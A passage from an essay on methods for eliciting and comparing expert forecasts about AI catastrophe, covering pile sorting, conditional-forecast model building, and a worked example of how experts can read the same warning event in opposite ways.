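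They therefore adapted a method from anthropology called pile sorting. The expert receives cards with AI safety terms on them and groups them in whatever way seems useful, explaining the choices aloud. She can add missing terms or put copies of one card in several piles. When the researchers described the method, they had so far tried it only among themselves and had found no good way to summarise the results. They also planned to include doubts about the model itself, such as whether its structure was right and whether anyone can forecast so far ahead. These doubts serve the same purpose as a catch-all and are just as hard to put numbers on.

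Molly's 2025 proposal, developed with Rajashree Agrawal, starts with conditional forecasts and builds a model from them. The expert names an event that would change her forecast, then an event that would change her forecast of that event, and so on. Each answer becomes a parameter of a model that she could not have written down at the start. Two people can then see whether they disagree about a parameter, its importance, or how it relates to other parameters.

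There is little evidence for the method. At a forecasting conference in 2023, Molly and Agrawal had half the room write intermediate questions about a difficult topic, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. The other half judged the questions by making forecasts. On average, they found questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 more informative than those people had written. The trial was very small and tested the quality of single questions, not whether the finished structure described anyone's beliefs.

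Recording a model's structure helps locate a disagreement. If two experts agree on every number in a model but not on the final forecast, at least one of them must think the model leaves something out or connects its parts wrongly. Averaging their answers to the narrow questions would hide this.

### When experts draw opposite conclusions

The second most informative event in *Conditional Trees* was AI systems taking away basic rights or services from many people by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year. The experts' answers implied that human extinction would be more than twice as likely if this happened. Will Aldred, who read the institute's summary, found their confidence surprising. He wrote that such an event would suggest that AI is dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting, and that the second effect could outweigh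 the first.

The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question of this kind. It added that the adversarial collaboration had asked about warnings in which AI killed many people or caused great damage. The worried participants in that collaboration, many of whom also took part in the interviews, would have lowered their forecasts of catastrophe after such a warning, mostly for the reason Aldred gave.

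An invented example shows how both answers can be sensible. An expert thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard to control, she gives a warning a 40% chance and catastrophe a 30% chance. If it is easy, she gives them 10% and 2%. A warning would raise her probability that AI will be hard to control to 80%, and a period without one would lower it to 40%.

| | Credence that AI is hard to control | Probability of catastrophe |
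|---|---|---|
| No warning | 40% | 13.2% |
| Warning, and governments do nothing | 80% | 24.4% |
| Warning, and new rules halve the risk | 80% | 12.2% |

The warning is equally strong evidence about AI in both of the last two rows. An expert who expects no response will call it bad news, and one who expects strong new rules will call it slightly good news, even though they agree completely on how hard AI is to control. An elicitor who asks only how the warning would change their forecasts of catastrophe would wrongly conclude that the experts disagreed about AI.

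An event can therefore stand in for a model only if experts agree on how likely it is under each model, and they must be asked separately about its effect on the outcome. Christiano and Yudkowsky each gave one probability, presumably from his own point of view. If each had also estimated the chance of a gold medal assuming the other's view was right, readers could have checked whether the two agreed on what a medal would show. If Christiano had thought a medal was 8% likely under either view, he could have lost the bet without having any reason to change his mind about AI.

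If the variance decomposition of the economists' forecasts is right, most of their disagreement about growth would remain even after an event revealed the pace of AI progress and they agreed on what it showed.
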